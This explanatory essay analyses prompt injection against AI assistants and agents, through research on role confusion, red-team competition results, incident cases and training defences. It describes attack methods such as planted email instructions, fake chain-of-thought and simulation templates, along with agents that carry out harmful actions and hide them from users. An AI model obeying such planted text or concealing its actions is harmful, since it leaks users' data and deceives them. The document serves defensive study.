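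Bratus, Locasto and colleagues point out in *Exploit Programming* (2011) that the target's own code carries out this attack, since its copying loop writes the false address and its normal return makes the jump. In 1997, a hacker called Solar Designer showed that attackers didn't have to supply instructions, because a standard library already in memory contained code for opening a command line. By 2000, others were chaining several pieces of existing code together, supplying only data that determined which pieces ran and in what order. The crafted input acts as a program for an unplanned machine whose instruction set is the target's features and bugs.

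Bratus and colleagues also recall the "Good Times" hoax, a warning about an email that would harm anyone who read it. Experts laughed, because email was plain text and plain text couldn't take over a computer. A few years later, mail programs began running code inside messages, and the warning became sensible advice. Now that AI assistants read email, even plain text can be dangerous.

Dullien gave a more precise definition in 2017 in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts with the machine the programmer intended, which has a finite set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The real program simulates this machine on a general-purpose computer. A weird state is any state of the computer that matches neither an intended state nor a normal step between two intended states. When the program keeps running from a weird state, its ordinary operations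 become a weird machine, and the attacker's inputs act as its instructions. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that makes the weird machine break a security property of the intended machine.

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each with a password. An attacker who makes n attempts should have at most an n in 2³² chance of getting someone else's secret. The attacker may interrupt the server once and flip any single bit of its memory, except in a few protected cells.

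In one version of the server, each entry contains the memory address of the next. An attacker who flips one bit in one of these addresses makes the server read an entry from the wrong place. The attacker's next request makes the server overwrite the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict and then use to collect the secret. Another version stores everything in a simple table. Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version gives no real advantage, because an attacker who can't flip a bit could achieve the same with at most 10,000 extra steps.

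Both versions run on the same general-purpose machine, so the machine's universality can't explain why only one is exploitable. Dullien deliberately defines exploits by the security property they break, not by whether the attacker gains a Turing-complete machine.

Language models only partly fit the idea of a weird machine. Dullien argues that sending input to a machine is always a form of programming. The developer sees the code as the program and the input as data, while the attacker sees the reverse. This applies to an assistant that reads email, but a model that follows a sentence in an email hasn't entered a weird state, because its developer trained it to follow written instructions. Nor has anyone specified which of a large language model's states are intended. The nonsensical-looking strings that search programs find on open models are closer to programs for a weird machine, because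 no developer intended them to mean anything.

The idea applies better to the assistant as a whole. The assistant's designer wanted it to send mail only on the user's behalf, so sending a message at a stranger's request breaks a security property, even if the network and the surrounding software each worked normally.

### One email, from inbox to tool call

Suppose Maria asks her email assistant to summarise her unread messages. The software sends the model the operator's system prompt, descriptions of tools for reading and sending mail, and Maria's request. The model writes a call to the reading tool, and the software fetches three messages, including one from her bank and one from a stranger. The stranger asks about an invoice, then asks the assistant to forward the bank's message to an outside address.

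The software adds all three to the row of tokens, with markers that label them as tool output. In the notation of Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, the model's input is now

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩,

where s is the system prompt, u is Maria's message and d is the data. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content, but all three arrive in a single row, and most of it may be d.

The model's next token depends on s, u and d together, and it may begin either a summary or a call to the sending tool. If the call has a 2% probability and the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, about one run in fifty will start the call. The tokens already written then make the rest of the call more likely, including the outside address and the text of the bank's message.

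The software recognises a tool call, checks that the assistant may send mail from Maria's account, and sends the message. The mail server handles it as an ordinary message from an authorised account. The software then adds a confirmation to the row, and the model writes the summary, which may be all Maria sees.

This attack may need only one ordinary sentence, which an attacker can write without a search program. The harm comes from the model having a sending tool and from Maria's private mail being in the same input as the stranger's text.

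### Why the assistant can't just ignore instructions in emails

An assistant that ignored every instruction in its data would be safer but would also fail at some of its legitimate tasks. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is part of the content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate command if the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. Similarly, a request for details of a company's stock market launch may be fine from a colleague and an attack from anyone else.

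Knowing the sender doesn't fully solve this. A colleague may have an infected account or be an attacker, and an outsider's email may contain facts the user needs. An attacker can also split an instruction between two documents that each look harmless, hide it in a part of a web page that browsers don't display, or make it apply only if the user later asks to pay an invoice. Chang and colleagues warn that if the assistant saves such an instruction to its memory, the instruction may return in a later session as trusted guidance.

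Some attacks don't need an instruction. If Maria asks her assistant to pay an invoice, a false account number in the email is enough to divert the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes separating instructions from data as a key research problem, but argues that it is unlikely to be a complete solution because false data can reach a tool's arguments even if the model follows no outside instructions.

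Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, therefore suggest judging whether each flow of information is appropriate in its context. For instance, a bank message may go to Maria's accountant but not to a stranger. They argue that an attacker can still always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the rules to prevent this will block some legitimate flows.

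This argument is plausible for a model that has to decide from text alone, but it seems weaker for a system that can check facts elsewhere. For example, a human secretary who gets a strange request by email can phone the supposed sender.

### How models represent who is speaking

Role markers should at least help a model tell Maria's words from a stranger's. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye and colleagues tested how strongly a model's internal vectors reflect these markers. They put each passage of ordinary web text between the markers for five roles in turn: system prompt, user, chain of thought, assistant's reply and tool output. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the role from each token's internal vector. The passages were identical for all five roles, so the classifier could learn only the differences that the markers caused. For any new token, the classifier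 gives a probability for each role.

The researchers applied it to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The model's reasoning scored 85% on average for "chain of thought" with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When the researchers marked the entire conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% for "chain of thought" and only 2% for "user".

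Ye and colleagues found much the same with real conversations and four open models. When text from users carried the markers for tool output, the classifier still scored it between 76 and 88% for "user" and never more than 20% for "tool". The classifier had learned only from markers, but it responded mainly to style. They conclude that the models represent text that merely sounds like a role in much the same way as text marked as that role.

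They also designed an attack to exploit this. A second language model writes fake reasoning in the target's typical style, concluding that the target should comply, and the attacker adds that reasoning to a request or a web page. Γ has a simple version of the same weakness because it can't distinguish steps it wrote from steps in the input.

Six models were tested on 313 harmful requests. They complied at most 4% of the time with the bare requests or standard jailbreaks, and about 60% of the time on average when fake reasoning was added. In another test, agents had to summarise a web page and protect a file of secrets. Ordinary injections succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded in 26%. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56 and 70%.

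The quality of the argument made little difference. Absurd justifications, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers reworded the fake reasoning to remove the model's typical style but keep the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. The text's average score for "chain of thought" also fell, from 79% to 29%. The model's real reasoning scored 68%, so the imitations had looked more like reasoning than the model's own reasoning did.

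To test ordinary agent injections, Ye and colleagues put one fixed command into 212 templates, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. They scored how strongly the model represented the command as user text before it wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The score predicted success even among templates that claimed the same role.

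This is good evidence that role confusion contributes to prompt injection, but it doesn't prove that role confusion is the whole mechanism. A template that raises the score could also make the command more persuasive in other ways. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish six ways to construct an injection, including faking the source, giving the model a reason to comply, and changing the situation it is supposed to be in. Ye and colleagues leave open whether role confusion explains other kinds of attack.

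They also claim that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's internal vectors. A linear classifier can't establish this, because the vectors could carry information about the markers in a form the classifier doesn't detect. The models they examined have 20 to 120 billion weights, and larger ones may differ.

The low success rate of ordinary injections shows that models can learn to resist familiar attacks without reliably representing roles. Ye and colleagues think this resistance is mostly memorised and will keep failing against new attacks. It can also block legitimate requests, since a model that treats every upload request as suspicious may refuse one from its own user.

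### A theorem that no model can separate them perfectly

If a trained model confuses roles, better training might fix it. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) tries to prove that training can't fix it completely.

Their theorem is about a property called semantic-faithful control. It covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or save something to memory. These decisions may depend on what untrusted text means, but not on how its author encoded it. If s is the trusted text, u and u′ are two untrusted texts with the same meaning, and Y stands for the model's decisions, the property requires

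Y(s‖u) = Y(s‖u′).

If Maria's assistant ignores the stranger's request in plain English, for example, it should also ignore the same request in a simple code.

The proof has three parts. In the first, someone sees one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. Even the best possible method has an error rate of

½(1 − TV),

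where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of vectors and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

Suppose there are only three possible vectors. Trusted text produces them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and untrusted text 10%, 20% and 70%. The total variation distance (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences, or ½(0.6 + 0 + 0.6) = 0.6. If both kinds of text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is (1 − 0.6)/2, or 20%. The lowest possible rate is zero only if no vector can come from both kinds of text.

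Second, the attention result at any position that influences a decision is the sum of a trusted part and an untrusted part, as it was for a prefix and a query. The untrusted part must have some weight somewhere, or the assistant couldn't summarise an email, so the stranger's text enters the same computation that determines whether to call the sending tool.

Finally, the same message can be encoded in endless ways, and training covers only a finite number of them. Nothing in the network's design forces it to make the same decision for encodings that training didn't cover. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism operating only inside this shared computation can guarantee semantic-faithful control for every input.

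### What the theorem leaves open

The overlap in the first part is certain only for the vectors that enter the network, where the word "send" gets the same vector whoever wrote it. After that, attention mixes in information about the surrounding text, including any role markers, so Pant and colleagues have to assume that the vectors still overlap at the positions that matter.

They support this assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B. They compared vectors from system prompts and user messages using a statistic that is zero when two distributions are identical. It rose from 0.61 at the start of the network to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. The two groups therefore differ throughout the network, but these values don't establish whether they overlap, since distributions with no overlap could produce similar values.

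Another theorem casts doubt on the assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that in standard models with randomly chosen starting weights, different prompts almost surely produce different internal vectors, even after training. Suppose the software puts a reserved marker before every email and stops senders from using it. A word in an email then follows different text than the same word in Maria's request, so its vector will also be different. With exact arithmetic, TV would be 1 and the lowest possible error rate would be zero.

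Real models round their numbers, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes when it restates this result, so some vectors could still coincide. The larger problem is that a model may not use the information its vectors contain. Even if that information might be enough to identify who wrote a word, the model may rely mostly on style, as in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

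The last step of the proof also doesn't follow. Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on a finite set of encodings doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on a new one, and then conclude that the property fails there. But a model can behave correctly on a new encoding even without that guarantee. For example, a network whose output weights are all zero would be useless, but it satisfies the property perfectly because it makes the same decision on every input, even though its attention covers untrusted text.

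Semantic-faithful control also isn't the same as resistance to prompt injection. An assistant that obeyed every stranger in every encoding would have it too.

The theorem is therefore best read as a reason not to expect a guarantee from training alone. It doesn't predict how often attacks succeed, because a model is imperfect in the theorem's sense whether it fails once in a trillion attempts or every other time. The 20% error rate in the example is for guesses about single vectors, not the share of attacks that succeed. In Pant and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five attacks, although the attacks changed the length or wording of some replies.

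The theorem also doesn't apply to systems where something outside the transformer decides whether a tool call may go ahead. If ordinary software lets Maria's assistant send mail only to her contacts, even a completely confused model can't send the bank's message to the stranger's address. Pant and colleagues also exempt networks that process trusted and untrusted text separately or attach labels that no text can forge. Such a label could identify who wrote a sentence, but wouldn't by itself make the model act on that information.

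### Buffer overflows and SQL injection

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to buffer overflows, since memory holds both code and data, much as a prompt holds both instructions and content. Defending against buffer overflows took about three decades and several layers of protection. Compilers added check values next to return addresses, operating systems randomised memory locations, and processors gained a setting that marks parts of memory as data that must never run. Attackers found ways around each of these, for example by reusing library code, but together the protections made attacks much harder. Newer programming languages prevent most such errors from the start.

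The comparison supports using several imperfect defences, but it does not extend to the processor setting. A processor executes each instruction at a definite moment, so the hardware can check then whether the memory holds code or data. A language model has no separate step for executing a sentence. Every token contributes to the next prediction, whether it works as a command or as information.

People more often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, the attack it was named after. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless shop website might build a query by putting whatever a customer types in the search box straight into its own command. Punctuation in the customer's text can then end the search term early, and the database treats the rest as another command.

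The standard fix is a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the customer's text separately. The database has already determined the command's structure, so whatever the customer types can only be a search term.

David C, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar remedy. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can mark data as data or train a model to give instructions priority, but the technology doesn't enforce the distinction, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

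Models do learn to distinguish roles to some extent, but his main point holds because a learned tendency is much weaker than a rule the database can't break. The tasks also differ, since a database never has to interpret a search term, whereas an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it. A designer can sometimes get closer to a parameterised query by letting the part of the system that reads strangers' text output only a number or a yes-or-no answer. As Jacob and colleagues argue, such a value can't contain a new command, though it can still be wrong.

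David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Maria's assistant is a deputy because it can send mail from her account and the stranger can't. Developers can usually fix a conventional confused deputy, but David C thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he suggests, it may not be a good use for a language model.

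He also fears that as companies build language models into most of their software, they will face a wave of attacks like the SQL injection attacks that peaked around 2010. At that time, many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of break-ins and data leaks before safer defaults made SQL injection rare.

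## How often are deployed systems redirected in practice?

There is no reliable count of successful prompt injections in everyday use, partly because victims often don't notice them. Researchers instead measure how often attacks succeed in tests. The results depend heavily on who attacks, how many attempts they get and what counts as success.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a three-week public competition on the platform of Gray Swan, an AI security company. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, helped design it. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models.

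In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In other scenarios, the agent repairs code or operates a website through screenshots. Attackers saw the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls.

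An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply didn't reveal it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

By this measure, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Opus in 13.

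These figures leave out the many cases in which an agent carried out the harmful action but mentioned it in its reply, so agents carried out the action more often than the figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the action less than a quarter of the times it carried it out, which implies that it carried it out in about 2% of attempts. An attacker who wants a file or a payment may not care whether the user finds out afterward.

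Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know which tools the agent has. But the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a determined expert might beat the average even with less information. The organisers also switched off the chain of thought for most models, which may have raised the rates by making the models easier to hijack. When the researchers later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked without a chain of thought and 30% with one.

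More capable models weren't reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on hard science questions and its resistance to attack was weak enough to be due to chance, much as the UK AI Security Institute had found for jailbreaks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also worked on the analysis. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that security comparisons give buyers information that capability scores don't. In a separate evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones, for example into sending phishing emails or running malware.

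### What worked, and on which models

Of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, fake reasoning had the highest success rate, at 4.3%. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models mistake text that sounds like their own reasoning for their actual reasoning. However, telling the agent to skip its safety checks worked almost as often (4.1%), as did promising rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%).

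One reusable template, which presented the situation as a simulation, worked with minimal changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios the organisers had written and on nine models. A single participant contributed every version of it.

The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. Attacks that had succeeded on Opus worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had succeeded on Qwen worked on Opus. Someone who practises on an easy open model may therefore learn little about attacking the most robust closed ones. This qualifies NIST's observation that some attack strings from open models also work on closed models.

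### Results for newer models

Since the competition, developers have reported much lower success rates for some attacks. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, wrote these attacks as user messages. Attacks hidden in tool output succeeded 3.77% of the time, about 75 times as often. Hidden attacks on two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, succeeded 3.32% and 2.94% of the time.

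Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests, so 2.87% of the indirect attacks succeeded. A real gap between the two is plausible because an agent has to use the material its tools return to do its job, though the direct and indirect tests may simply differ in difficulty.

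Anthropic's results come partly from the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes the earlier, even larger competition that the benchmark grew out of. In one month, attackers tried 1.8 million times to make agents based on 22 models violate their operators' policies, and more than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, succeeded.

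*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, reports that in 19 scenarios from this benchmark, single attempts succeeded about 18% of the time on Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time on Claude Mythos Preview. The rate for Mythos Preview was still near zero when attackers had 100 attempts. VentureBeat reports from Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that persistent attackers got past Opus 4.6's defences more than half the time. In September 2026, Anthropic described the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

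Google's models have also improved. In the replay by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. But the attacks were created before Gemini 3 Pro was tested, and nobody had adapted them to that model.

Attacks designed for harder tasks can still work on newer models. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* compares many models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on models from every provider, and describes its benchmark as the only one known to have broken Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor is a security company and benefits when agents look vulnerable, but its result is a reason not to treat a near-zero score on one benchmark as immunity.

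None of these percentages can rank the companies. GPT-6 Sol's 2.87% and Mythos Preview's 0.1% come from different attackers, tasks and definitions of success.

### Why a small percentage can be a large risk

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore about 63%.

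| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attacker may be able to make a thousand attempts with little effort, for example by sending one email to each of a thousand people.

However, attempts are often far from independent. Suppose that 1% of attack texts always work on a certain assistant and the other 99% never do. The average success rate is 1% whether an attacker sends 100 different texts chosen at random or sends one randomly chosen text 100 times, but the chance of at least one success is 63% in the first case and 1% in the second.

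Real attack texts also vary widely in how often they work. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed successful attacks against the same models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Across all attempts on Opus 4.5, the success rate was 0.5%, so a text that has worked once is far more likely to succeed than an average one.

The risk also depends on the task. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario, and 24 of the 37 scenarios remained unbroken. If attackers had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, only about 7 would have. Attackers could choose their scenarios, which may explain part of the difference, but Opus was probably much safer in some tasks than in others. An operator whose agent does one of the less safe tasks faces a higher risk than average.

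The chance of success can also change over time. In the competition, attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 began to succeed much faster once participants discovered templates that worked widely. In a real product, the provider may notice early attempts and block the attacker, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

For Mythos Preview, the formula seems to overestimate the risk. A rate of 0.1% per attempt would give a 9.5% chance of success in 100 independent attempts, but the measured rate was still near zero.

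Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. An agent that reads 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would encounter one about every 100 days. If 1% of them worked, that agent would follow one about every 27 years, but a company with 10,000 such agents would see about one successful attack a day. These figures don't apply to targeted attacks, because an attacker can email a chosen victim instead of waiting for the victim's agent to find a web page.

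### Using a narrow bot as a free assistant

In the mildest cases, a user gets a bot to do something outside its job. Damianakis and Psounis give as examples a translation tool that writes code and a support bot that recommends a competitor. The underlying model could already write code, so the user has only selected an ability the operator wanted to keep out of the product.

Redirecting a deployed system may not require an attack. An operator who tells a bot to help customers with their orders hasn't forbidden it to write a poem. OpenAI's tests of direct attacks measure how often users override an instruction, so the attacks' low success rates don't show that off-purpose use is rare.

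The operator pays for the extra computing, a small-scale version of the theft that Elsayed and colleagues foresaw in 2018. The operator can lose more if the bot can make offers or move money. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists car dealerships' chatbots among the systems whose manipulation could cause financial harm. It also describes how, in November 2024, someone got an AI agent called Freysa to transfer $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. But Freysa was a public game in which players tried to get the agent to hand over its money, so the $47,000 was the winner's prize rather than a loss to an unsuspecting company.

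### One planted instruction, one harmful action

Many of the cases from 2025 and early 2026 that Brodt and colleagues collected work like the stranger's email in Maria's inbox.

| Case | Product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email made the assistant leak data without any action by the user |
| ForcedLeak, July 2025 | Salesforce Agentforce | Customer records leaked |
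| Copilot Backdoor, August 2025 | GitHub Copilot | The assistant inserted a hidden weakness into software, and the change could pass human review |
| GeminiJack, December 2025 | Google Gemini Enterprise | Sharing a document or calendar invitation was enough to make company data leak |
| Notion AI, January 2026 | Notion AI | Personnel data leaked |

These attacks needed few resources. For ForcedLeak, an attacker would have had to spend $5 on an expired web domain that Salesforce still trusted.

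Since 1995, browsers have followed the same-origin policy, a rule that stops one website from reading another's data. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026). The browser still enforces the policy on websites, but the agent has the user's access to all of them.

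*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, to bypass their safeguards and leak login details.

Restricting where an agent can send data doesn't always prevent leaks. VentureBeat describes how PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, to send out private data through an Anthropic web address that its restrictions allowed. The attack worked with the small model Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5. Simon Willison objected that it was unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate a prompt injection.

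### Instructions that persist and spread

Brodt and colleagues argue that some injections now resemble malware, and call them "promptware". They divide these attacks into seven stages, adapted from a standard model of computer break-ins, and apply the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below follow their case-by-case table.

| Stage | Meaning | Cases out of 36 |
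|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's text enters the model's input | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model disregards a restriction | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instruction survives for later use | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends new instructions to the compromised system | 2 |
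| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, programs or users | 11 |
| Action on objective | The system does what the attacker wanted | 36 |

None of the three cases from 2023 involved persistence, but 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. Overall, 22 cases reached four or five stages, and none reached more.

This shows that products have become more useful to attackers, since an assistant without memory or tools can't support most of the middle stages of an attack. It is weaker evidence that attacks in general are becoming more complex, because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases, and researchers get more attention for a new kind of attack than for repeating an old one.

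Their definition of persistence is also broad. In half of the 12 recent cases, the instruction stays in an email, document or similar source that the assistant may retrieve again. By that definition, almost any malicious email that the user doesn't delete counts as persistent.

An instruction in the assistant's memory is more serious because it can enter every later conversation, whatever the user asks. In September 2024, a demonstration called SpAIware planted such an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to keep leaking data. A month later, another researcher-built attack, ZombAI, made ChatGPT repeatedly fetch new commands from a web page, so the attacker could change its behaviour after the original injection. In January 2026, Reprompt did something similar to Microsoft Copilot, but only for the length of the session.

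Some attacks also spread from one assistant to another. Morris II, a demonstration from March 2024, made email assistants copy the malicious text into outgoing messages, which could then compromise the recipients' assistants. In December 2025, AgentHopper spread between coding assistants through shared code. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation caused Google's assistant to operate smart-home devices and let the attacker secretly watch the user over Zoom.

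### Demonstrations and crimes

All 21 cases from 2025 and January 2026 in this collection appear to come from researchers demonstrating attacks or reporting vulnerabilities, as do the browser attacks and the attack on Claude Cowork. These cases prove that the products were vulnerable, and many prove that an attacker could have done real harm. They don't prove that criminals used the same methods.

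There is much less published evidence of criminal use. Damianakis and Psounis report that Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. This suggests growing interest among attackers, but Google counted attempts, most of which may never have reached a vulnerable agent. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. The estimate implies that companies have had such breaches, but it doesn't show how many.

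The shortage of known crimes is only weak evidence that they are rare. In the competition, more than 8,000 successful attempts met the organisers' criteria, which nearly always required the agent's reply to hide what had happened. A user who received such a reply might never report anything. A company that discovers an attack may also prefer not to publicise it. If successful crimes are still rare, the models' resistance is probably not the only reason, because testers keep finding ways past it. Criminals may have easier ways to make money, or may not yet have found enough agents with access to valuable accounts.

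### Did any attack need universal computation?

None of these attacks seems to have needed a model that can run arbitrary programs. The attackers got systems to read files, send messages or change code, all of which their operators had already enabled. Some attacks waited for a later event, but that takes only a simple condition. A five-stage attack isn't a long computation either, since a single tool call can complete a stage.

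ZombAI comes closest to a universal machine. It combined a language model with lasting memory and a supply of new instructions, much like the external-memory system in Schuurmans's first universality proof. In principle, such a setup might run any program, but the demonstration used it only to deliver commands that the model could follow in the ordinary way.

Attackers who want to run arbitrary programs can get an agent to run conventional malware, which is far more reliable than having the model simulate a program step by step. In a 2025 demonstration, an injection led the coding agent Devin to run malware that gave the attacker remote control. Brodt and colleagues point out that in such cases, the language model only provides initial access, and everything afterwards happens outside the prompt.

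## Which defences work if the model can be redirected?

Suppose Maria tells her assistant to find the invoice in her mail and pay it. Her plumber billed her €400, but an attacker has broken into the plumber's account and altered the invoice. The attacker might add an instruction to forward Maria's bank statements to an outside address or to pay a different account. Or the attacker might add no instruction and just change the amount to €4,000.

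Developers can train the model to ignore planted instructions, or change the network so that it handles outside text differently. Both make the model less likely to obey the attacker. Developers can also assume that it will sometimes obey, and limit what can happen when it does. Only this last approach can rule out any attacks completely, though it can't rule out all of them.

An assistant that stops whenever an email looks suspicious is safe but not very useful. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can deal with a jailbreak by refusing, whereas in a prompt injection the user's request is legitimate. The assistant has to ignore the planted text and still do what the user asked, such as paying a plumber.

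### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

Warning a model about planted instructions does little on its own. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), such a warning in the system prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B only from 17.0% to 14.8%, and the rate rose in banking tasks. With the same warning, 1.1% of attacks succeeded against a version of the model that had been through security training.

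Security training usually teaches the model an instruction hierarchy, a ranking like OpenAI's Chain of Command in which text from tools has no authority. One well-known method, Meta-SecAlign, takes an ordinary exercise, such as summarising a passage, and inserts the instruction from a second exercise into the passage. It then trains the model to make the answer to the original exercise more likely relative to the answer to the inserted one.

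This seemed to work well. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign about 2% of the time.

### When attackers adapt

A real attacker can study a defence and change the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second*. In their main method for attacking agents, a language model proposes planted instructions, software tries them on the target and scores the results, and the model rewrites the most promising ones. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in a competition.

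| Defence | Method | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Screens the text with a classifier | Over 90% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

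Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. In an earlier study by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, adaptive attacks got past eight defences more than half the time.

These percentages aren't comparable with the rates per attempt in competitions, because the search could make hundreds of attempts at each task. They are also mostly for smaller or older models. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), recent work has found that automated optimisation attacks are less effective on larger, newer models. On a subset of the tasks, the search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers between them succeeded in all.

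Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in a test never proves it robust. None of the 12 defences they tested works by restricting what a redirected agent can do.

### Training against stronger attacks

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, identify two reasons why Meta-SecAlign failed. One is its training formula, which compares the new model with the original. Let r be the new model's odds of giving the good answer rather than the bad one, and r₀ the odds for the original model. The strength with which an example pushes the new model towards the good answer is proportional to

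1 / (1 + (r/r₀)^β),

where β is a setting, here 0.1. Meta-SecAlign calculates r₀ from the text with the planted instruction. The original model is easy to fool, so r₀ is low, and training eases off once the new model does somewhat better. SecPO instead calculates r₀ from the clean text, on which the original model behaves well.

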